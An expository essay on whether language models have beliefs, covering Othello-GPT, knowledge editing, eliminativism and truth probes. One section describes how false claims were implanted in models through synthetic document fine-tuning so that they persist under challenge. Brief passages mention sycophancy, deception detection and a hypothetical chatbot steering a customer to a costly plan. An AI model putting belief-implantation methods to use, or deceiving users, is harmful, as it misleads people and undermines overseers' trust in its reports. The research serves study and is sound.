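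All four conditions come in degrees, and no single one is enough. Early truth probes were accurate on simple sentences but failed on sentences containing "not". Use is the condition that matters most for prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein think use is harder to check for a belief than for something like grammatical number, because nobody has a good overall picture of a model's algorithm, and the model could use a belief in many different ways.

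### Do language models represent the world?

Goldstein and Levinstein asked whether language models satisfy the main philosophical theories of representation. Much of their evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the model learned to continue games with legal moves.

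On *informational* theories, a state can represent something only if it carries information about it, as smoke does about fire. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the standard measure of how much information a state R carries about a feature z:

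I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Here H(z) is our uncertainty about the feature, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state. If a square is equally likely to be black or white, we start with one bit of uncertainty. A probe that is wrong one time in ten, for either colour, leaves about 0.47 bits, so the activation must carry at least 0.53 bits about the square's colour. Carrying information is an easy requirement to meet, because almost everything carries information about something.

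*Causal* theories also require the state to affect what the system does. When researchers edited Othello-GPT's activations to represent a square as having changed colour, the model changed its moves to suit the altered board. This is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence because it rules out the possibility that the probe could find the positions of the pieces in the activations but the model didn't use them.

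On *structural* theories, a representation works like a map, in which the relations between the symbols match the relations between the places. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, along with examples of how to name the 1's position. After seeing examples only for north and east, GPT-3 could also name south and west. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that its concepts of direction already stood in the right relations to one another. This is indirect evidence about internal states, because Patel and Pavlick tested the model's answers.

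*Teleological* theories use a state's history to explain what it represents. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and it represents those objects because responding to them helped the toads' ancestors catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays the role of evolution because it preserves weights that reduce errors. Training doesn't work on random mutations as evolution does, but they see no reason why that should matter. Their argument makes it plausible that some states have the function of tracking the world, but we can't use it to identify which ones.

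Goldstein and Levinstein also report evidence against world representations in language models. Some researchers think Othello-GPT computes its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Larger models that have learned that A is B sometimes can't say what B is. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may exist but be very complicated and sensitive to context. Such a representation would help a forecaster predict behaviour only in the contexts where the model uses it.

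### Why memorisation is not the whole explanation

The lookup chatbot is a serious alternative to this account, because language models have enough weights that they could store an enormous table of patterns. Yetman argues against it on the grounds that a table only gives answers for the entries it contains. For example, someone who has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 can't use it to find 13 × 12.

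Othello-GPT passed a test of this kind. Li and colleagues retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, then tested it on games of every kind. It made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, against 99.99 per cent for the original. A model that could only look up sequences it had seen should have done much worse.

Patel and Pavlick ran a similar test with colours. They showed a model sixty pairs of colour names and numerical colour codes from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. They then rotated the whole colour space, which made each pair wrong but kept the relations between colours the same. If the model had memorised the real codes, this should have ruined its performance, but it scored 36 per cent. When they scrambled the pairs at random, which destroyed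 the relations too, it scored 13 per cent. The scores are low, but the difference between the rotated and scrambled results suggests that the model was using the structure of the colour space.

Yetman concludes that language models sometimes work by processing representations, but leaves open whether any of these are beliefs. In these cases, the tests rule out a lookup table more clearly than they rule out a collection of narrow rules, some of which might also work on new games. Yetman replies that behaviour is robust only relative to some range of conditions, so a rule that works across a wide enough range can count as part of a representational explanation.

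How much a model uses a representation can also vary within a single task. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, Othello-GPT often selects a move before it has computed the board state. By then, almost every empty square is a legal move, so the model doesn't need the board state to find one. Editing its board representation would probably be a poor way to predict its late moves.

### Why stable goals are harder to find

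Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that models represent the world than that they have stable dispositions to act. Rewording a question slightly can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. The coding agents they describe carry out long plans, but the user sets the goal, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. The agents' training, prompts and instructions may also conflict.

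They consider two replies. The first is that each conversation may create a new agent, so the one playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem another wrote yesterday. Predictions within a conversation would then be reasonable, but there would be little reason to carry them over to the next. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the varied behaviour. The sycophancy experiments with a private grader are evidence against that particular goal.

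In their view, representationalists have an easier task than interpretationists, because they can examine the network while they wait for better behavioural evidence. This advantage is limited, because even on a representationalist account a belief has to guide behaviour in the right way. A state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another may not qualify.

### Believing and accepting

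Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that a state that meets all four conditions still might not be a belief. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's notion of *acceptance*, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. For example, a caterer who thinks forty guests will come may order food for sixty, because running out would ruin the party. She treats sixty as settled when she orders, though she would still bet on forty.

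Acceptances guide action, can concern any subject and have to fit together reasonably well. A model that accepted whatever encyclopaedias say, without believing it, would be accurate too. According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers distinguish beliefs, which respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, from acceptances, which change with what is at stake. A probe that sorts true sentences from false ones in a single setting can't detect that difference. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin by observing how models behave under different instructions, prompts, tools and conversation histories.

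They draw a parallel with a criticism of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who argued that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Krakauer and colleagues also discussed fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. To study how these fish avoid jamming one another, researchers had used signals that covered the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals, and by applying such signals they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. The example supports starting with behaviour, but the researchers still had to look inside the fish to find the filter.

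Friedman and Duede also report Cappelen and Dever's more radical argument that mechanistic findings are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. To argue against sufficiency, Cappelen and Dever imagine a module that constrains how a person's brain works without being directly part of its neural circuits. Recording neurons would never reveal the module, though we couldn't explain the brain without it. As for necessity, Herrmann and Levinstein themselves point out that people explained one another by beliefs and desires long before anyone could examine a brain.

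The imagined module is less of a problem for language models. Anything that shapes a model's output has to be in its weights, its activations, its input or the software around it, and a developer has access to all of these. But the example does show that a developer can have access to every number without knowing what the numbers do. Friedman and Duede don't go as far as Cappelen and Dever, and think mechanistic work is still worth doing.

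Behavioural studies can produce useful forecasts without settling what models believe. Friedman and Duede describe experiments in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics, and observed related choices, such as picking disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. This finding is useful to anyone deploying a model for long conversations. But the models may have been persuaded, or they may have been going along with the conversation, and we would expect them to act differently in each case when the subject comes up in an unrelated task.

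### What behaviour leaves open

Representationalists can reply that behaviour is also incomplete evidence of what a model believes. Suppose a chatbot recommends an expensive phone plan to a customer who asked for a cheap one. It may wrongly believe that the plan is cheap, or it may have no goal of saving the customer money. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that having more true beliefs helps a model whether it wants to tell the truth or to deceive, so we can't predict much about what it will say from its beliefs unless we also know what it wants.

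Yetman gives a human example. Maha is driving home by her usual route when she gets a call asking her to collect the children from school, and she later arrives home with them. She may have had a map in her head, but she may also have tried every street or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn. If she had arrived without them, she might still have had an accurate map but found the road closed.

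Elementary decision theory shows why the problem is so persistent. Suppose an agent can gain G by relying on a claim if it is true, and will lose L if it is false. With credence p in the claim, it should rely on it when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

A bold choice could therefore come from high confidence or from not caring much about the loss. More observations narrow the possibilities. For example, we could tell the phone-plan chatbot the real prices and see whether it changes its recommendation. If it does, it may have been mistaken before, or it may have detected that somebody was checking. No single observation is decisive, but measuring p independently would remove one unknown.

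### An experiment to separate belief from acceptance

Given the objection and the reply, one could combine the two approaches by varying the context, as Friedman and Duede recommend, while measuring an internal state. Suppose a model handles orders for a furniture company. A customer wants 100 chairs by Friday, and the stock record lists 100 in the Leeds warehouse. The model can promise delivery or have somebody count the chairs first. A promise gains 10 points if the chairs are there and loses L points if they aren't. Having them counted first scores 0.

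The researcher would first use activation patching on other stock records to find a state that makes the model plan as if the goods were there, and choose a way to measure its strength. She would then vary how reliable the record is, how serious a broken promise would be, and what the question is for. In half the trials, the model would plan the order. In the other half, it would read the same details about the order, but tell an insurer how likely the chairs are to be in Leeds. She would have to measure the state after the model has read all of this.

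| Change | If the state is a belief | If the state is an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The record becomes more reliable | Gets stronger | Changes little while the plan still needs the assumption |
| A broken promise becomes more costly | Stays the same | Gets weaker |
| The insurer asks instead of the customer | Stays the same | Disappears or loses its effect |

The model's choices alone wouldn't show whether it believes the chairs are there or merely accepts it. If the record is right 80 per cent of the time, a promise is worth making only when 0.8 × 10 > 0.2 × L, which means L must be below 40. A model with a steady credence of 0.8 should therefore promise the chairs when L is 5 and have them counted when L is 100. A model that merely accepted that the chairs were there could make the same choices by dropping the assumption when it became too risky. The difference should show in the internal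 state and in the answer to the insurer. If the record is right 95 per cent of the time, the limit rises to 190, so a believer should make the promise even when L is 100.

The researcher could also test this by patching, copying the state from a trial with the 95 per cent record into one with the 80 per cent record. If the state is a belief, the model should become readier to promise the chairs when L is 100, and should also give the insurer a higher probability. If it is an acceptance, the promise should be affected but not the estimate. To check that alarming words about costs don't simply disturb the measurement, she could include a record of some tables that nobody has ordered. The corresponding state for the tables shouldn't change with the cost of a broken promise about chairs.

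The results might not fit either column. A state that didn't change with the cost but differed between the two purposes might be a *fragmented* belief, one available to a system for some tasks but not others. A state that changed with both the evidence and the cost would be neither a belief nor an acceptance as philosophers define them, and Chalmers would expect researchers to invent a more precise category for it.

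The researcher could also use the same data to forecast the model's choices on new orders from the probability it gave the insurer and the cost of a mistake, and then check whether adding the internal state makes the forecasts more accurate. If it doesn't, a forecaster doesn't need to measure that state, even if it turns out to be a belief.

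## The case that mechanistic accounts will replace mental terms

*Eliminativists* hold that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, is a false or dispensable theory that a better science will replace. Interpretationists and representationalists disagree about what a belief is, but both expect to keep using the word once we understand the mechanisms.

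Philosophers first argued for this about people, where it faces two objections that don't apply to language models. The first is that we seem to observe our own beliefs by introspection, but our introspection can't show us whether a chatbot has any. The second is that anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs presumably believes it, but a person can deny that a chatbot has beliefs while having beliefs herself.

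### A theory that has stopped improving

The philosopher Paul Churchland gave the best-known version of the argument in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He treated folk psychology as a set of rough laws. For example, if someone wants X and believes that doing Y is the best way to get it, they will tend to do Y unless something interferes. Such laws can be false, and Churchland thought these made a poor theory. A good theory keeps explaining new things, but folk psychology does not explain why we dream, how we learn and remember, or what goes wrong in mental illness. According to *Eliminative Materialism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also argued from the record of other folk theories. Folk physics and folk biology were badly wrong, and minds are harder to understand than the motion of falling objects.

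Defenders of folk psychology replied that it has inspired a lot of successful research, and that a theory can leave things out without being false. They also pointed out how well it predicts what people do, and argued that the best explanation is that people really have beliefs. Churchland responded that familiar theories always look successful. Chemists who explained burning by a substance called phlogiston didn't notice how badly their theory was doing until they had another one. For the same reason, anyone who feels that she can usually tell what ChatGPT will say needs a record of her failed predictions as well as her successful ones.

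A new theory can correct our ideas about something without denying that it exists. When physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they corrected many ideas about light but still accepted that it was real. Demons, by contrast, were rejected entirely, because nothing in the modern explanation of schizophrenia resembles an evil spirit. Eliminativists expect science to conclude that beliefs, like demons, don't exist.

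### How a network could work without beliefs

Critics complained that they couldn't even imagine a psychology without beliefs. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon offered one in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). Their argument has four steps:

1. Folk psychology treats beliefs as separate items. A person can gain or lose one while keeping most of the others. Each belief is about something, and each can cause an action without the rest.
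2. In some neural networks, one set of weights stores everything that the network has learned, and no part of it stands for a single proposition.
3. If human memory is such a network, nothing in us fits the description in step 1.
4. So if human memory is such a network, people don't have beliefs.

Suppose Alice drives into town. She believes that the library is open and that the bakery is open, and she wants something from each. When we treat these beliefs as separate causes, we assume there is a fact about which one made her drive in today, even if either would have been enough.

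Ramsey, Stich and Garon illustrated step 2 with a network of 16 input units, 4 hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 sentences, written as strings of ones and zeros, until its output was high for true ones such as "dogs have fur" and low for false ones. They then trained another network on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed throughout, and the researchers found no shared part that stood for any of the 16 sentences. If beliefs were separate items, we might expect the second network to be the first with one item added.

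An even smaller network shows how this can happen. Suppose each sentence is a pair of numbers, and the network multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. A positive total means "true".

| Sentence | Code | Total with weights (1, 3) | Total with weights (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | (2, 1) | 5, true | 5, true |
| Dogs have scales | (1, −2) | −5, false | 5, true |
| Wolves have scales | (1, −1) | −2, false | 4, true |

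With the weights (1, 3), both weights contribute to every answer, so neither is the place where the network keeps the fact about fur. Yet we can still reverse the answer about dogs and scales. We add twice that sentence's code to the weights:

(1, 3) + 2 × (1, −2) = (3, −1)

Every weight has changed, but the total for "dogs have fur" is unchanged because its code is at right angles to the one we added. The code for "wolves have scales" overlaps with the added one, so that answer flips too.

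It may therefore be possible to change facts separately in a network that doesn't store them in separate places. Folk psychology doesn't obviously require separate places either. When we say that Alice no longer believes the bakery is open, we don't mean that some spot in her brain is now empty. Dennett and others made this point against Ramsey, Stich and Garon, who they said had read too much into folk psychology. Other critics argued that with better analysis we could identify which stored information a network was using.

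### Can researchers change one fact alone?

Language models are much larger than a network with four hidden units, but they also use the same weights for every subject. Whether anyone can change a single fact in them is an empirical question that researchers studied a good deal before 2025, using models that are now old. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) set the sensible standard that changing one belief should also change the beliefs that follow from it but leave logically unrelated ones unchanged.

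*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tried to find where a model stores a fact. The researchers gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name until the model stopped answering "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring those in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, often brought the answer back. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one such layer much as we changed the weights in the table. It could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the researchers reworded the question.

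This looked like evidence against step 2, at least for language models, but two papers gave reasons for doubt the following year. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing a fact also changes what follows from it, such as who a footballer's teammates are after he changes clubs. Editing methods often changed the fact without changing its consequences. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the layers where this kind of tracing locates a fact are no guide to which layers are best to edit, and that edits could work well in other layers. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the researcher has found where the model stored the fact, because the edit may have added something that overrides it.

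### How deeply models hold implanted facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran a much more demanding test. They chose 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible news (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022) to obvious nonsense (gravity follows an inverse cube law). For each claim they wrote a description of several paragraphs of a world in which it is true. They then tried to implant the claims in the model Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, in three ways:

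- *Prompting.* Another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- *Surgical editing.* They broke the description into single-sentence claims and edited the weights with AlphaEdit, a more recent method in the same family as ROME.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning.* They trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

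One of the claims was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Besides asking about cakes directly, the researchers had the model write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also put the model under pressure by telling it that somebody had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense, by asking it to find the errors in a text that made the claim, and by having another model argue against it for four turns. A judge model classified each answer as matching the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

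Surgical editing did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. Prompting worked well on the indirect tasks, but the models often abandoned the claim under pressure. Document training did best. Except with some of the most absurd claims, the models usually applied what they had learned to distantly related questions and kept to it when challenged, sometimes trying to persuade their opponent.

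These results support part of the eliminativist's view but not her conclusion. Document training doesn't target any particular place in the network, and it worked better than AlphaEdit, which does. The comparison is a little unfair, because AlphaEdit can only take in a story one short statement at a time. But if a model applies a claim to its consequences and maintains it when challenged, the claim has most of the features we expect of a belief, whether or not it is stored in a particular place.

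The gravity claim is a harder case for anyone who predicts models from their beliefs. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether we assume that the model believes the law or that it doesn't, we correctly predict only one of these behaviours.

Document training may also fail the other half of the standard from 2021, that unrelated beliefs should stay the same. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They then asked each copy whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability it gave to the word "real". Each copy's score was its average probability for 24 real things minus its average for 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or a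 made-up river called the Ondari. A perfect score was 1, and a model that couldn't tell them apart would score 0. Training on a single false fact lowered this score but hardly changed the models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so someone who checked only those tests would have thought the change was confined to one fact.

Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each fact in a special tag ahead of its document so that the model would treat any new claim in the tag as something it already knew. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new claim without mentioning its source 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000, although the new claims came from the same generator as the training facts. The trained model gave in to objections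 more easily than models trained on one fact, but it kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones.

Anyone can replace one fact in this model's prompt by retyping a line. The network of 1990 stored information only in its weights, whereas a language model also carries information in its prompt and activations. So step 2 is false of what a model picks up during a conversation, even if it is roughly true of what the model learned in training.

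### False, dispensable or misleading

People who want us to stop using mental terms for models may be making any of three claims.

- *The terms are false.* Models have no beliefs, just as nobody has a demon.
- *The terms are dispensable for science.* The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this with weeds. Weeds certainly exist, but botanists have no use for the category, because it groups unrelated plants together according to what gardeners dislike.
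- *The terms mislead people in practice.* Someone who hears that a chatbot "knows" her address may expect other things of it that don't follow.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The editing experiments bear on whether belief talk is false only if beliefs have to be separate items. Showing that belief talk misleads people would require studying what users infer from it, which experiments on weights can't measure.

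The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued that psychologists should give up the category of emotion because it groups automatic reactions such as fear with states such as jealousy, which work quite differently. One could say the same about the "beliefs" of models. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a model prompted with a claim about oven temperature and a model trained on it might both write software that sets an oven to 450°F, but the prompted one was much more likely to back down in an argument. A forecaster most needs to know where the model got the claim, and saying that it "believes" the claim leaves this out. Still, human beliefs also vary in how well they stand up to argument, and we add "firmly" or "vaguely" rather than give up the word "believe".

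Some research would be hard to describe without mental terms. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that modeling a system as deceptive already means crediting it with intentional states, so researchers who avoid all such talk find it difficult to consider strategic deception at all. Suppose a model gives a user the wrong date for a deadline, either by mistake or so that the user will miss it. We would expect the model to act differently in these two cases when the user checks the calendar. Nothing rules out drawing this distinction in purely mechanistic terms, but doing so would probably require rebuilding much of what we mean by a goal.

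### The argument from next-token prediction

The most common argument against crediting models with beliefs is that they only predict the next token. Shanahan (2022) gave a careful version of this argument in *Talking About Large Language Models*. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then asks BOT, a simple chatbot, the same question. Both say Burundi. Bob understands that Alice wants to know something and means to tell her, and he could check a map. BOT's language model receives some text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argued that knowing which word is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, a model can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", though there is no fact about twinkling for it to know.

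He didn't think that training on human ratings makes much difference. The question becomes which of the likely words the raters would approve of, instead of just which words are likely. He also wasn't persuaded that a network might develop beliefs because they help it predict text. A model without access to anything outside the text can't check its words against the world, so in his view its mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth as such.

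*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, arguing that if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens, and if it has any intentions, it intends to predict the hidden token. This seems premature, because Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, yet it learned to represent the board and use that representation to choose moves. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) had already suggested why a model trained to predict text might learn more than statistics about text. What people write depends on what they think and want, so a model that can infer this will predict their next words better. Andreas claimed that models sometimes do infer it, though only roughly and in part. However, a model that represents a writer's beliefs doesn't necessarily have beliefs of its own.

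Shanahan later said in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that readers had misunderstood him. He said he had been asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, not claiming that models can't have beliefs because they are "just" next-token predictors. He thinks the word originally applied to creatures that go and find things out. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look inside and change her mind, which a simple chatbot can't do. The word becomes more apt as we add images, web searches, the ability to run code, and perhaps a robot body. By this standard, a coding agent that runs a test, sees it fail and tries another approach is much closer to having beliefs than BOT was. Shanahan's argument is mainly a warning that mental terms can mislead, and it gets weaker as models do more.

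According to *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), facts about prediction or training would make beliefs superfluous only if the mechanical and mental explanations were incompatible and the mechanical one were better.

They doubt that the explanations usually compete. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a token-prediction task and a logic problem, so a model may predict the word by solving the problem. They also share Shevlin's objection that if a lower-level account displaced beliefs in models, it would do so in people too. Churchland would have accepted that conclusion, so the dispute with him depends on which explanation is better.

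Explaining an output as token prediction gives us little help in predicting what a model will do, because the explanation fits every possible output. If BOT had said "Tanzania", we could have explained that as token prediction too. A more specific explanation can be tested. In the *Sally-Anne task*, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the model has to say where Sally will look. If we explain a model's success by its ability to keep track of what other people believe, we expect it to pass differently worded tasks that need the same ability. A critic might predict that the model will fail when the wording changes. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction follows from the idea that the model is matching superficial patterns. Token prediction by itself is compatible with success or failure. The dispute is then between two specific hypotheses about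 how the model works, and a mechanistic account could well be correct.

Defenders of mental terms accept that facts about training sometimes compete with a mental explanation, as when a model talks about its own feelings. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin explains that the training data and the supposed feelings are rival causes of the same words, so they can't be treated as descriptions of one system at two levels.

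Critics of mental terms also point to the odd ways models fail some tasks. Grzankowski and colleagues respond with the example of asking how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Early or small models often said "two", but so do many people who know it was Noah. A single such failure doesn't show that a person or a model lacks the relevant knowledge. But anyone who predicted a correct answer from that knowledge would still have been wrong.

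### New words for what models do

If mental terms fit models badly, we could invent better ones, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) recommend in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. When the Go program AlphaGo played its famous 37th move against Lee Sedol in 2016, it may have been responding to a pattern for which human players had no concept. But people may be able to learn such concepts, since Schut and colleagues extracted new ones from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

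According to Hewitt and colleagues, familiar labels also make us more likely to see what we expect. OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have made it clearer that the unit might differ from what we call sentiment in ways nobody had checked. A useful word also has to be general enough to use often, unlike a description of every weight, but specific enough to be informative.

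They tried this out by adding a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. They trained only the new word's vector, e, leaving the model itself alone:

choose e to minimise the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

Here x is a prompt containing the new word, y⁺ is a response that fits the word's intended meaning, and y⁻ is one that doesn't. L is a penalty that is smaller when the model favours y⁺ over y⁻.

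One new word stood for keeping to a requested length. On the test instructions, Gemma never complied when asked for 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, but it often did when the new word replaced "ensure" in the prompt. Another new word stood for variety, and was tested by having the model guess a number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random has a 69 per cent chance of hitting the right number within ten tries. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20 per cent even after 100 tries. With it, the guesses were much more varied.

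Both of those words convey a human idea to the model. To replace folk psychology, we would need words that convey the model's ideas to us, and Hewitt and colleagues tried only one. They had Gemma score its own responses, then trained a new word on the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in the new word's sense, Gemma gave an effusive one. When asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused to give a recipe, and refusals were often among the responses it scored lowest. The average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, a small difference. The training prompt also asked for a response "you think is" good, so the new word still depended on the mental term "think".

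### What a replacement would have to cover

Eliminativism is a prediction about a science that doesn't exist yet. Take again the user who tells a chatbot that her meeting has moved to Thursday, and then asks it for help planning the week. We can describe in a few words what the chatbot now takes to be true, and use that to predict how it will change the travel bookings, the reminder and the email to her boss. Researchers can already use circuits to explain some failures that we wouldn't have predicted from beliefs and desires, but they have no general theory of features and circuits that would let them make these ordinary predictions. A complete map of a model's circuits might not be enough to make them either. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't properly understand how it works. Even a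 theory that did make such predictions wouldn't show that Dennett's pattern was unreal.

Mechanistic accounts could also replace mental terms a few at a time. Some philosophers sympathetic to eliminativism, including Patricia Churchland, expect science to revise folk psychology heavily, keeping some of its categories and dropping others. The model trained on false physics shows what a small revision might look like. A forecaster could replace "it believes the inverse cube law" with "it calculates with the inverse cube law and rejects it when asked to look for mistakes." The second description is longer, but it correctly predicts the model's answers both when it calculates and when it is asked to look for mistakes.

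## Whether probes for truth find beliefs

Representationalists need a way to measure what a model believes without relying on what it says. The leading candidate is a *truth direction*, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. Researchers look for one by training a probe. If a truth probe could detect beliefs, it would help with cases like the model trained on false physics, whose behaviour left its beliefs unclear.

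### How researchers build a truth probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, followed a typical procedure with the model LLaMA3-8B:

1. They collected statements that they knew to be true or false on six topics, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" and "The giant anteater is a fish".
2. They gave the model one statement at a time and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 12, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. They chose that layer because true and false statements differed most there, relative to the variation within each group.
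3. They fitted a classifier to the activations and the labels.
4. They tested it on a topic they had left out of the training data.

The usual classifier is *logistic regression*:

P(true | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (h − μ)))

Here h is the activation, μ is the average of the training activations, and w holds one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers. Multiplying each number in h − μ by its weight and adding the results gives a score, and a positive score means the statement is more likely true than false. Training adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and the resulting w is the truth direction.

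The last token is the natural place to probe because only its activation can depend on the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023) also found, using activation patching, that this token's activation carries information about the statement's truth.

Testing a probe on a topic left out of its training guards against the chance that it has only learned something about cities or animals. Bürger and colleagues found a probe with this problem after removing the main truth-related directions from the activations. The new probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, but it failed on other topics.

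Researchers usually report the result as an *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1 and a useless one gets 0.5. A probe that gets 0 separates the statements perfectly but ranks them backwards.

### Why early probes failed on the word "not"

The first truth probes seemed to work well. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a model's activations for statements labelled true or false, and it distinguished the two with high accuracy. Burns and colleagues found a way to do this without labels. They paired each statement with its opposite and searched the activations for a direction that classified one as true whenever it classified the other as false.

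Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, tested both methods and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's probe, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on similar sentences containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere.

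Marks and Tegmark then found that a probe trained on affirmative and negated sentences about one topic could handle both kinds on other topics. That fixed the failure without explaining it. Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation, in which two directions account for most of the difference that truth makes to an activation:

activation = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both affirmative and negated sentences. The vector t_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

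To see what follows, suppose that an activation had only two numbers, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.2).

| Sentence | τ | p | Activation minus μ | Score along (1, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 1.2) | +2.44 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1.2) | −2.44 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −1.2) | −0.44 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1.2) | +0.44 |

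The affirmative sentences lie on a line through (1, 1.2) and (−1, −1.2), so a probe fitted only on them points along (1, 1.2). It gives "Paris is in France" a score of 1 × 1 + 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.44. But it gives "Paris is not in Japan" a score of 1 × 1 − 1.2 × 1.2 = −0.44, so it classifies a true sentence as false.

The same thing happens with longer vectors. A probe that points along t_G + t_P scores a true negated sentence at

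(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

so it gets negated sentences backwards whenever t_P is longer than t_G. If we train it on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences instead, the contributions of t_P cancel out. In the example the probe then points along (1, 0), and every true sentence scores +1.

In these sentences, the product τ·p is +1 whenever the city and the country belong together, as they do in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". So t_P may reflect whether the words match rather than whether the sentence is true. In affirmative sentences, the words match exactly when the sentence is true, so tests on those sentences alone cannot reveal the difference.

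Bürger and colleagues found that t_G separated true from false almost perfectly in real activations for both kinds of sentence, even on topics left out of training. It also worked on sentences joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in Gemma and Mistral models.

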